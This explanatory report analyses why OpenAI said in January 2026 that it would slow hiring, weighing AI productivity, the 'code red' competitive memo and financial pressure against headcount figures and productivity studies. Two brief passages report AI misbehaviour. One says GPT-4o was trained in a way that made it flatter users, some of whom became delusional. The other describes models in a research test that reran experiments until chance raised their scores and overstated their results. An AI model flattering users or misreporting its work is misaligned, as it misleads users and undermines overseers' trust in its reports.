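# Why OpenAI said it would slow hiring in January 2026: AI efficiency, the "code red" memo and financial pressure

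## What Altman said and how the press linked it to money

OpenAI is the American company that released the AI chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. On 26 January 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company planned to "dramatically slow down" the growth of its staff. He said OpenAI expected new AI tools to let fewer people get more done. At least one journalist soon linked the slowdown to OpenAI's finances. The company was losing billions of dollars a quarter and planned to spend more than $1 trillion on data centres. Eight weeks earlier, with competitors gaining on ChatGPT, Altman had sent staff a "code red" memo.

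### The company and its staff

OpenAI began in 2015 as a research laboratory. OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote in *Joining OpenAI at 10* that nobody planned a consumer or business product at the start, yet three years after ChatGPT launched, 800 million people were using the company's products every week and a million business customers were building on its models.

OpenAI's money comes mainly from individuals and employers who subscribe to ChatGPT and from companies that pay to run its models inside their own products. ChatGPT is the larger business. Isaac and Griffith (2024) reported in the New York Times, citing OpenAI's financial documents, that the company expected about $3.7 billion in sales in 2024, with $2.7 billion from ChatGPT and $1 billion from businesses using its technology.

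OpenAI's headcount has to be pieced together from scattered reports. The company had 375 employees in January 2023, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Make a Difference, Not Just Noise* (2023). It had around 1,000 when the engineer Calvin French-Owen joined in May 2024 and 3,000 a year later, by which time he had been there longer than about 70% of his colleagues, according to his account in Shibu's *Here's What It's Like to Work at OpenAI* (2025) and by the blogger Willison (2025). In September 2024, the New York Times reported more than 1,700 employees, four in five of whom had started after ChatGPT came out, in an article that also ran as The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024).

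OpenAI probably employed between 4,000 and 4,500 people when Altman spoke at the town hall. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, put the staff at roughly 4,000 in 2025. Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, put it at about 4,500 in March 2026, when the company planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year.

Some published headcounts are higher. SQ Magazine's *How Many People Work At OpenAI?* gives 770 employees for November 2023, which fits the other counts, but 3,531 for September 2024, about twice the New York Times figure for that month. It also mentions estimates of 6,400 for July 2025. If those were right, OpenAI would have shrunk by almost a third before March 2026, and nobody reported such a drop, so the lower counts are the better guide.

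In French-Owen's year at OpenAI, the company added about 2,000 people and tripled in size. Over the next ten months or so, it added about 1,500 and grew by half. The number of people added each month hardly changed, from around 170 to 150, but the percentage growth rate fell steeply. The counts are rough, and the last one dates from two months after Altman spoke, but OpenAI's percentage growth was probably slowing well before he announced a slowdown.

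### The question and the answer

The town hall was for people outside OpenAI, not its staff. Altman announced it on X the day before as an event for "AI builders", people who make products with AI models, and said OpenAI wanted their feedback as it started on a new generation of tools. ASCII.jp (2026) reported that he called it an experiment with a new format and said OpenAI would stream it on YouTube at 4 pm Pacific time. The event's page on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman*, also described it as a conversation with builders from across the industry.

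*OpenAI Town Hall with Sam Altman* (2026), an unofficial summary of the hour by Stellar Moments, also lists founders and students in the audience. Audience members asked about the price of AI models, the poor prose of a recent one, the risk of engineered diseases and whether small children should use computers. The summary does not cover OpenAI's own finances.

Altman made the remark on hiring when someone asked whether AI had changed how OpenAI hires and interviews, according to Gairola (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Plans To 'Dramatically Slow Down' Hiring*. He also described a new kind of interview test, in which the company would give a candidate a task that one person could not have finished in two weeks a year earlier and watch the candidate do it with AI in 10 to 20 minutes.

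Altman then said more broadly that OpenAI was planning to slow its growth "because we think we'll be able to do so much more with fewer people". This was a forecast, and he did not say that AI had already taken over the work of some number of employees. "Fewer people" must mean fewer than OpenAI would otherwise have needed, since in the same answer he said the right approach was to "hire more slowly but keep hiring". Gairola reports that Altman stressed this was not a hiring freeze or a move away from human workers.

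Altman also gave a second argument, which was that hiring is hard to undo. He did not want OpenAI to hire "super aggressively", discover that AI could do much of the work, and then have "some sort of very uncomfortable conversation" with the people it no longer needed. He hoped other companies would avoid this too. Suppose a company is considering hiring fifty people to answer customers' emails, but suspects that software may be able to answer half of them within a year. Even if the software is useless today, the company has a reason to wait, because it may prefer some slow replies now to dismissing twenty-five people later. So Altman's position could be sensible even if AI had not yet made anyone at OpenAI more productive.

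Altman finished by warning that companies slow to adopt AI would eventually lose to "a fully AI company" that had no such hesitations (Tarre, 2026, *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers*). According to Stellar Moments, he described that rival as a rack of chips with no employees, and conceded that the advice sounded self-serving from someone in his position.

The first question was whether cheap, AI-written code would destroy programmers' jobs. Altman answered firmly that far more people would end up creating software and that demand for it was not slowing. That fits a little awkwardly with his own company's plan to slow hiring, a tension Stellar Moments points to. Both statements can be true, though, if many more people make software while each company needs fewer of them.

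In these accounts, Altman gives no target for the year, no date by which hiring would slow, and no earlier rate for comparison. "Slow down how quickly we grow" could therefore refer to the percentage growth rate or to the number of people added. OpenAI's headcount tripled to 3,000 in the year to mid-2025. If it had doubled in the following year, its growth rate would have fallen from 200% to 100%, but it would have added 3,000 people, 1,000 more than the year before.

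### Who brought money into it

The first reports did not mention OpenAI's finances. Gairola, writing for Benzinga the next morning, presented the remark alongside other technology executives' comments on AI and work. Tarre included it the same day in a long list of Altman's predictions, under the heading of AI co-workers. Business Insider discussed it in the context of a weak US job market, and the freely readable copy of its story does not mention the code red.

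The technology site Futurism made the link to money in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, an article by Tangermann whose headline also mentions a tightening "financial crunch". Tangermann opened with the code red memo, which he described as coming while "financial pressure loomed and competitors gained ground". He added that OpenAI had just announced advertisements in ChatGPT, which Altman had called a last resort in 2024. He then wrote that OpenAI was spending cash at an immense rate, that its revenue was far behind its plans for well over $1 trillion of data centres, and that unnamed experts had warned it could run out of money within 18 months. He discussed the town hall only after this. "So maybe it's not surprising", he wrote, that the company was slowing down.

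Tangermann wrote in Futurism that OpenAI was looking to slow hiring as it continued to lose billions of dollars each quarter, "as Business Insider reports". It is unclear whether he was crediting Business Insider with the whole sentence or only the part about hiring. His article alone therefore doesn't justify citing Business Insider for the quarterly losses, and still less for the idea that losses caused the slowdown.

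The press had linked the "code red" memo to OpenAI's finances before the town hall. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) had described the memo as a call for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT at the expense of other projects. The Daily Upside then attributed that call to OpenAI's finances, citing expected losses and $1.4 trillion of promised spending on computing. Tangermann later added the hiring remark to this story.

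His argument is an inference from timing. He cites no employee, document or investor connecting the hiring plan to a shortage of cash, and his wording ("maybe", "could be indicative") is suitably cautious. But Altman's silence about money is only weak evidence that money played no part. Altman was speaking to people who buy AI tools from OpenAI, and crediting those tools for the slower hiring would appeal to them far more than saying the company wanted to save cash. He might have given the same answer whether his motive was efficiency, saving cash or both.

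### What the financial words mean

Tangermann moves quickly between quarterly losses, cash burn, the date the cash runs out and planned spending on data centres. These measure different things, and an invented company is the easiest way to show how much they can differ.

Larkspur sells an AI tutor and has 100 employees. Its **compute** is the rented chips that train and run the tutor, plus the data centres that house them and the power they use. Last year customers paid Larkspur $10 million. It spent $12 million on salaries and $11 million on compute, and gave its employees shares worth $3 million.

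Those costs come to $26 million, so Larkspur made an **operating loss** of $16 million. This is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including those that use no cash, such as the shares. Suppose some investors had also lent Larkspur money on terms that let them take shares instead of repayment. If the shares rise in value, so does what Larkspur owes those investors, and its accountants may have to record the increase as a loss. If that loss is $4 million, the **net loss**, the final figure in the accounts, is $20 million, even though no money has moved.

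Larkspur paid out $23 million in cash and took in $10 million, not counting new funding. The $13 million difference is its **cash burn**. If it has $26 million in the bank and keeps burning cash at the same rate, its **runway**, the time before the money runs out, is two years.

Larkspur's loss last year can be correctly given as $20 million, $16 million or $13 million, but only the $13 million figure determines how long its cash will last. JBizNews' *OpenAI Lost Nearly $39 Billion Last Year* reported, from leaked audited accounts, that OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025. For the same reason, readers can't work out from that figure alone how soon the company would run out of money.

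Promises of future spending affect cash only when the payments begin. If Larkspur signs a contract today for an extra $50 million of compute, payable over five years, last year's loss doesn't change. But once the payments begin, cash burn rises from $13 million to $23 million a year, and the same $26 million lasts less than fourteen months. New investment extends that time. At the old rate of burn, every $13 million raised funds another year. Each new employee adds a salary to the burn, so hiring more slowly keeps the burn from rising as fast but doesn't reduce current spending.

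### Three explanations

Altman said OpenAI would slow hiring because it expected its AI tools to let each employee do more, and it did not want to hire people it might soon have to dismiss. Another explanation is competition. Rivals were gaining ground, and on this account Altman wanted existing staff to concentrate on ChatGPT, which rapid hiring for other projects would have made harder. The financial explanation is that OpenAI, with heavy losses and enormous plans for compute, had to hold down its other costs, or at least show investors that it was trying to.

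These explanations can all be true at once. A company that is short of cash has more reason to find out how much work AI can take over, and one that drops its side projects needs fewer people. But the explanations lead to somewhat different expectations. If efficiency was the main reason, OpenAI should have kept hiring slowly even after raising a lot of new money. If the main reason was a shortage of cash, hiring should pick up again once investors have supplied more. If the point was to concentrate on ChatGPT, the change should appear mostly in which teams grew, and total hiring may not have slowed much.

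## Altman's explanation: AI lets fewer people do more

Altman's remark was a forecast. Because laying people off is costly, he could justify slower hiring if he had good reason to expect AI to do much of the work soon.

OpenAI was unusually well placed to make that forecast because it was building the next models itself. In April 2026, at a discussion recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), Altman said that "given what we see" he expected extremely capable models quite soon, though he conceded that "we may hit some wall". If a company believed this and kept tripling its staff every year, it would be hiring many people for jobs it expected to disappear.

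### Hiring for a job that may not last

Some invented figures show how strong the expectation has to be. A company can hire an engineer whose work would be worth $600,000 a year and who would cost $500,000, a gain of $100,000 a year. But with probability p, AI makes the job unnecessary after a year. Ending the job would then cost $250,000 in severance pay, managers' time and lost morale among the remaining staff.

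The company can hire now, or wait a year and see what AI can do. Compared with waiting, hiring now gains $100,000 for certain but carries a chance p of losing $250,000. The expected gain is $100,000 − p × $250,000, so the company should hire now only if p is below 40%. Later years don't affect the comparison, because if the job survives, a company that waited can fill it then and earn the same $100,000 a year from that point on.

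If p is 10%, hiring now is worth $75,000 on average. At 30% it is worth $25,000, and at 50% it loses $25,000. Waiting is therefore the better choice at 50%, even though the job has an even chance of surviving and the engineer would earn the company money for as long as it lasted.

| Change to the example | Yearly gain from the hire | Cost of ending the job | Hire now if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
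| None | $100,000 | $250,000 | 40% |
| The work is worth $650,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 | 60% |
| The work is worth $550,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | 20% |
| The engineer costs $550,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | 20% |
| Ending the job costs $500,000 | $100,000 | $500,000 | 20% |
| Ending the job costs $125,000 | $100,000 | $125,000 | 80% |
| Ending the job costs under $100,000 | $100,000 | under $100,000 | any level |

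Lowering the value of the work by a twelfth, from $600,000 to $550,000, halves the break-even probability. The probability would instead rise to 80% if AI could threaten the job only after two years, because the company would collect $200,000 first. So Altman had to expect the change soon as well as think it likely.

The example also shows why a company in this position would slow its hiring without stopping. If p is 30%, a new employee has to bring in at least $75,000 a year more than they cost, and only some candidates will do that.

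The argument has a serious weakness, though, because AI also changes what a new employee is worth. If AI tools make the engineer 20% more productive, the work is worth $720,000 and the break-even probability rises to 88%, so AI becomes a reason to hire. Altman's conclusion follows only if OpenAI's existing staff, using AI, could do most of what the new engineer would have done, so that one more engineer adds less than before.

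That depends on how much useful work OpenAI was leaving undone, and Altman's other answers at the town hall suggest its engineers still had plenty to do. According to Stellar Moments, he said OpenAI had "screwed up" the writing quality of a recent model because it had limited bandwidth and put most of its effort into reasoning and coding. He also said the company had not yet invested much in making its models faster. The shortage behind these choices may have been of chips more than people, however.

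### What OpenAI knew about its own staff

OpenAI's best evidence concerned Codex, its coding agent, which takes an instruction in ordinary language and then writes and tests code by itself, sometimes for hours. On 4 December 2025, seven weeks before the town hall, *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) reported figures from Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience. More than 92% of technical staff used Codex. Engineers who used it completed about 70% more "merged pull requests", which are packages of changes accepted into the company's code.

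If 70% more accepted changes meant 70% more useful work, six engineers could do what ten did before, and OpenAI would have ample reason to hire more slowly. But Nicholson doesn't say what the 70% is relative to. If Huet was comparing users with non-users, the non-users were at most 8% of technical staff and probably not typical. If he was comparing the same engineers before and after, other things had changed too. Engineers can also raise the count by splitting their work into smaller changes.

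Nicholson's article also comes closest to describing a very small team doing a large job. Aaron Friel, an OpenAI engineer, had Codex rewrite an existing software tool in a different programming language, starting from an empty folder. The run took about 12 hours. Codex split the work among several sub-agents, updated a written plan as it went and set up a "watchdog" agent to check the work against the requirements. On an earlier project, Codex had worked for seven hours to produce about 500 lines of changes, over more than 200 rounds of testing and revision.

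These examples are impressive, but they are two projects by one engineer, and Nicholson doesn't estimate how long either would have taken by hand. The rewrite was also a favourable case because Codex could check its version against a finished original. Nicholson says the goal was full compatibility with that original but doesn't say whether Codex achieved it.

The interview task that Altman described at the town hall sounds even more dramatic. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, so a candidate who finishes in 20 minutes something that one person could not have done in two weeks is working at least 240 times as fast. But OpenAI would choose that task because AI is good at it. An engineer also has to decide what to build, talk to colleagues and check the results. If writing code fills half of an engineer's week and AI makes it 240 times faster, the engineer finishes the whole week's work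 only about twice as fast. Altman was also describing a test OpenAI would set, and he gave no results from candidates.

Altman's own expectations went well beyond this. Stellar Moments quotes his forecast that by the end of 2026, $100 or $1,000 of computing and a good idea would produce software that would have taken "teams of people a year to do". He also expected AI as capable as GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model at the time, to cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027. Someone who believed both forecasts would put p far above 40% for many programming jobs.

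Altman's plan, however, was for the whole company, including its many employees who are not programmers. In a 2026 account of how agents were changing work, OpenAI reported that its average engineer had moved most of their use of the company's products to Codex by December 2025, but that legal, finance and recruiting staff did so only around April 2026. At the April discussion, OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet recalled that "in the past few months" many researchers had gone from writing most of their own code to having AI write it. So in January OpenAI had some evidence of large gains among its engineers, but much less evidence of gains among other staff.

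OpenAI, which sells Codex, supplied all of these figures. The Next Web pointed out that no independent party had verified the usage figures and that OpenAI did not say whether it encouraged staff to use the product. Companies sometimes credit AI for hiring decisions that have other causes, a practice known as AI washing.

### What outsiders had measured by then

In the best-known experiment at the time, however, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it was making them faster (METR, 2025). METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the experiment between February and June 2025 with programmers working on open-source software, whose code is public. The programmers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

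METR called the result a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and the tools were much better by January 2026. But programmers can still be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up, which is a reason for caution about any company's impressions of its own staff.

Another METR measure gave Altman more support. A model's **time horizon** is the length of task it can complete with a given chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Claude Opus 4.5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had the best result METR had recorded before the town hall. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its time horizon was about 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

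METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post on a later update, puts the doubling time for more recent models at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. Projecting both rates forward a year roughly shows what a well-informed person could have expected in January 2026. By the end of the year, AI would complete 16-hour tasks half the time at the slower rate, or 48-hour tasks, which are longer than a normal working week, half the time at the faster rate.

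A company can't rely on an employee who fails half the time, so the 80% figures may be the better guide to hiring. If they grew at the same rates, they would reach only an hour and a half or four and a half hours, depending on the rate. Altman's forecast was reasonable in January 2026, but uncertain. Published trends supported the view that AI would take over large pieces of a programmer's work within a year or two, but gave much less support to the view that whole jobs would disappear.

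### What later studies found

METR had started a second experiment in August 2025 and published the results four weeks after the town hall. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the developer who gained most.

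These numbers are probably too low, and METR considers them unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. An experiment that leaves out such tasks will miss the largest gains. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

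Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied OpenAI's engineers using the published code of Codex, which includes a record of every accepted change. It had three AI models estimate how long each change by the 41 main contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then counted the days on which one person's changes added up to more than 12 or 24 estimated hours.

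| Quarter | Days with at least 12 hours of work | Days with at least 24 hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (part) | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (part) | 25.1% | 8.2% |

In the last quarter before Altman spoke, these engineers had no more exceptionally productive days than in the previous spring. The number jumped in the quarter in which he spoke, and the increase continued into the next. This timing fits a correct forecast better than a description of a change that had already happened. The lack of an earlier increase also seems slightly at odds with Huet's 70% figure, although engineers could merge many more changes without having more exceptionally productive days.

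Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something simpler. For a typical change, the highest estimate from the three AI judges was 2.5 times the lowest. Even in spring 2026, three-quarters of working days contained less than 12 hours' worth of output.

Surveys give higher numbers. In a METR (2026) survey in early 2026, technical workers said that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, and its speed by 3 times. METR doubts figures of this size. Its own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged AI's effect on their work before. In a separate review, METR (2026) found that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed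 the questions. OpenAI's reports about its own staff deserve the same caution.

The strongest later support for Altman's forecast comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance explained about 80% of the acceleration.

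The estimate is uncertain because it rests largely on an index that combines many AI benchmarks, and METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the data. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the rest of the case. Still, the result surprised people who had studied the question closely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

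Two things limit what this can show about OpenAI's hiring in January 2026. First, METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025, the period Altman would have been looking back on. Second, faster progress doesn't have to mean fewer people. If AI doubles the speed of research, a laboratory can keep its old pace with half the researchers, or keep all of them and move twice as fast. A laboratory with rivals close behind will be strongly tempted to keep them all.

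AI was also still a long way from doing a researcher's whole job. In October 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. The benchmark was a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

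Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them better scores, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Someone therefore had to check everything, which uses up part of the time saved. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still failed to match it. This test covered one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been very fast. But in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

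Altman's argument can still hold despite these failures, because a company can need fewer people even if AI can't do anyone's whole job. If AI takes over a fifth of the work of each of five engineers, the company doesn't need to hire a sixth, though it still needs all five. The evidence from 2026 supports this fairly well for programming, but it is much more mixed for research, and there is hardly any for the rest of OpenAI's staff.

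### Would demand for engineers not rise?

Altman's plan to hire more slowly was in tension with his statement at the same event that demand for software was not slowing. The questioner had raised the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Cheaper code might likewise increase demand for software so much that more engineers are needed.

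However, demand for engineers can rise across an economy even as individual companies employ fewer of them. For example, 1,000 companies with ten engineers each employ 10,000 in total. If AI lets each company halve its team to five, that total falls to 5,000. But if AI also makes software so cheap to make that 2,000 more companies start writing their own, with five engineers each, the total rises to 15,000.

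Altman's claim also covered people who aren't professional programmers. He expected most people to use software written for one person or a handful of people, and to adapt it constantly. If this counted as engineering, he said, according to Stellar Moments, software engineering would make up a larger share of the world economy. A doctor who asks an AI agent for a better appointment calendar would then count toward that growth. Software engineering could grow in this sense while companies like OpenAI hired fewer programmers. Tarre reports that Altman also expected programmers to spend their time very differently, with much less typing and debugging.

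This reply works less well for OpenAI than for most companies, because OpenAI sells the tools that all these new software makers would use. More of them would mean more work for OpenAI, and its headcount would grow if the work grew faster than each employee's output. If the work doubles and each employee does 70% more, OpenAI needs about 18% more people, where without AI it would have needed twice as many. If the work triples, it needs about 76% more. AI has slowed staff growth in both cases, so even the near-doubling of headcount that OpenAI was planning by March 2026 would not disprove Altman's explanation.

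## The competition explanation: what the code red memo asked for

Altman credited AI with letting OpenAI hire more slowly. But eight weeks earlier, in the "code red" memo, he had told staff to delay several projects and improve ChatGPT because Google and Anthropic were catching up. A company that takes on fewer projects needs fewer new teams, so competition could have slowed OpenAI's hiring even if AI had saved nobody any work. Whether it did depends largely on what the memo asked for and how long Altman meant the delays to last.

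### What Altman told staff

Altman sent the memo on 1 December 2025. The Wall Street Journal and the technology news site The Information saw it, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*. Most other coverage repeats their reporting, though Bloomberg also spoke to people familiar with the memo.

Press reports quote only a few of Altman's own words from the memo. *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) repeats The Information's report that he wrote, "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT". The Journal article reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) quotes him on his top priority, improving OpenAI's models through "better use of user signals", and adds his statement that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". Bloomberg put the word "surge" in quotation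 marks, but it came from a person describing the memo and may not be in it.

User signals are records of which answers people like. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained its models on the answers they chose. LM Arena is a public website that ranks models in a similar way, by asking visitors to choose between two answers. Training on user signals had helped make an earlier model, GPT-4o, extremely popular. It had also helped make that model flatter its users, some of whom became delusional, and families had begun to sue. This matters to the question of hiring because OpenAI already had the data and the engineers who knew how to use it.

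The rest of the memo is available only in paraphrase. Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, better at adapting to each user and able to answer a wider range of questions, according to the Journal's report as summarised in Fox Business' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman issues ‘code red’ to bolster ChatGPT’s quality*. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025), which relied on The Information, adds image generation to these goals. Bloomberg reported that Altman did not say exactly which fixes should come first, but the Journal's quotation from the memo about user signals suggests that he did.

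To make room, Altman put off advertising, a personal assistant called Pulse, and health and shopping agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks for a user. He said OpenAI would delay these projects rather than scrap them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). A week later, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that he also wanted an eight-week pause on side projects such as Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

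The extra effort was to come from OpenAI's existing staff. Altman set up a daily call for those responsible for improving ChatGPT and encouraged staff to move to their teams temporarily. He also promised a new reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering) for the following week, and said it beat Google's latest model in OpenAI's own tests.

### Why Altman was worried

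In an earlier memo, Altman had warned staff that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and that he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit". *OpenAI CEO Warns of 'Headwinds' From Resurgent Google* (Palazzolo, 2025) made the warning public on 20 November. Palazzolo wrote that Altman had sent the memo "last month", in October, before Google released its Gemini 3 model. Goldman dates it to the last week of November, which can't be right, since Palazzolo's article was already out.

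In October, according to The Decoder, Altman called it "critically important" that most of the research team keep working towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He favoured "very ambitious bets" even if OpenAI fell "temporarily behind in the current regime". But the Journal reported that executives declared a "code orange", one level below red, that same month and pushed staff to speed up ChatGPT's growth. By December, Altman had made ChatGPT the priority.

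Gemini 3 came out about two weeks before the code red. It overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena and, according to SiliconANGLE, set a record on MathArena Apex, a test of hard problems from recent mathematics contests. A week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and said it beat Gemini 3 on several programming and computer-use tests.

*Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) compiles figures comparing OpenAI with its rivals that autumn.

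| Measure | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | over 800 million a week | 650 million a month in October, up from 450 million in July | not given |
| Website visits, November 2025 | 5.844 billion, down from about 6 billion in October | 1.351 billion, up 14.3% on October | not given |
| Share of the business market (Menlo Ventures) | 27% | 21% | 40% |

The first row understates ChatGPT's lead because it compares Gemini's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly users. Someone who opens a chatbot once a month counts in every monthly total but in only about one weekly total in four, so Gemini's weekly figure must have been below 650 million. ChatGPT's visits fell partly because November is a day shorter than October. If the October total was 6 billion, ChatGPT's daily web visits hardly changed, while Gemini's rose by about 18%. ChatGPT still had more than four times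 as many visits as Gemini.

OpenAI's trouble was more immediate among business customers. It disputed Menlo Ventures' market share figures, pointing out that the investment firm had invested in Anthropic. But The Information had separately reported that Anthropic was likely to earn more than OpenAI in 2025 from selling developers and businesses direct access to its models, so Menlo Ventures was probably right that Anthropic was ahead.

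The competitive threat turned out to be real. By August 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, against about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to TIME figures cited in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Altman told TIME that OpenAI "clearly had some missteps as a company" in both its products and pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model.

### Fewer projects, fewer new teams

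OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" at a Fortune conference on 9 December. "For a company that's doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing", he said. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, reports that he acknowledged its importance given how much OpenAI's headcount and number of projects had grown. That remark, which Nolan paraphrases, is the closest any executive came to connecting the code red with the size of the staff, but Lightcap didn't say that OpenAI had too many people or should hire fewer.

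Still, dropping projects can reduce a company's need to hire. Suppose Larkspur, the invented company with an AI tutor and 100 employees, plans to launch a homework app, a tool for teachers and a quiz game this year. Each needs ten new people, so Larkspur expects to grow by 30%. Then a rival releases a better tutor. If Larkspur drops the app and the game to concentrate on its tutor, it needs only the ten new people for the teachers' tool. If five of its employees were already working on the app and the game, they can move to the tutor, so Larkspur doesn't have to hire for that either.

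New employees also take up the time of their colleagues, who have to interview them, explain the software and check their code. The people best able to do this are often the ones a company most needs on its main product. In an eight-week push, a new engineer might take up more of the team's time than they save. So a company in this position may reasonably hire fewer people for a while, even for the product it is trying to improve.

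But delaying projects reduces hiring much less than cancelling them. If Larkspur postpones its three projects by eight weeks, it still hires all thirty people, two months later. Altman's memo asked for delays, and the eight weeks after 1 December ended on 26 January, the day he told the town hall that OpenAI would "dramatically slow down" its growth. The delayed projects, and hiring for them, should have been restarting then by the original timetable. The code red can explain a slowdown in 2026 only if Altman had meanwhile decided to narrow the company's work for longer.

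OpenAI had declared code reds before. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said its leaders had used them to make employees set aside less important work when they wanted a "focusing effort on one particular topic". Invezz (2025), by contrast, describes a code red as "reserved for existential threats". Kahn and colleagues mention earlier code reds over the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI tripled its staff in the year to mid-2025, so if it declared any of the earlier code reds in that year, they did little to slow hiring.

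Not every part of the company narrowed its work in December. According to the Journal article reposted by Low, OpenAI's new hardware division, which was developing devices for using AI, had recently been "hiring aggressively from Apple". Altman told journalists that week that he expected Apple to be OpenAI's main rival in the long run. He therefore had a reason to recruit engineers for a product that didn't exist yet, even while competition with Google gave him a reason to concentrate on ChatGPT.

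### Was it really about money?

Many early reports on the memo also discussed OpenAI's finances. An Associated Press story in Newsday, for example, mentioned the company's lack of profit and its promised spending on compute. The Journal warned that if rivals kept gaining, OpenAI might be unable to pay for its computing contracts. Both reports gave these points as background and did not attribute them to Altman's memo.

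None of the journalists who described the memo mentioned a limit on hiring or spending, so it probably didn't contain one. Reporters at two news organisations had seen the text, and they are unlikely to have reported the delay to Pulse but left out a hiring freeze, which would have been a big story at the world's most valuable startup. Only the full text could confirm this.

Kahn and colleagues describe the code red memo as preparing staff for "rough vibes" and economic headwinds, which makes it sound more financial than it was. Those expressions come from Altman's October memo, where he was predicting how Google's progress would affect OpenAI's business. The published extracts contain nothing about cutting costs.

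Altman's decision on advertising also fits poorly with a shortage of cash. OpenAI had already been testing shopping advertisements, according to iTiger's *Code Red Alert! OpenAI Halts Ad Business*, so it could have expected income from them fairly soon. Kahn and colleagues call advertising and an expanded shopping service "major revenue generators that the company was counting on" to break even by 2030. A company short of cash would normally speed up such projects. Moving engineers between teams doesn't save money either, because the company still pays their salaries.

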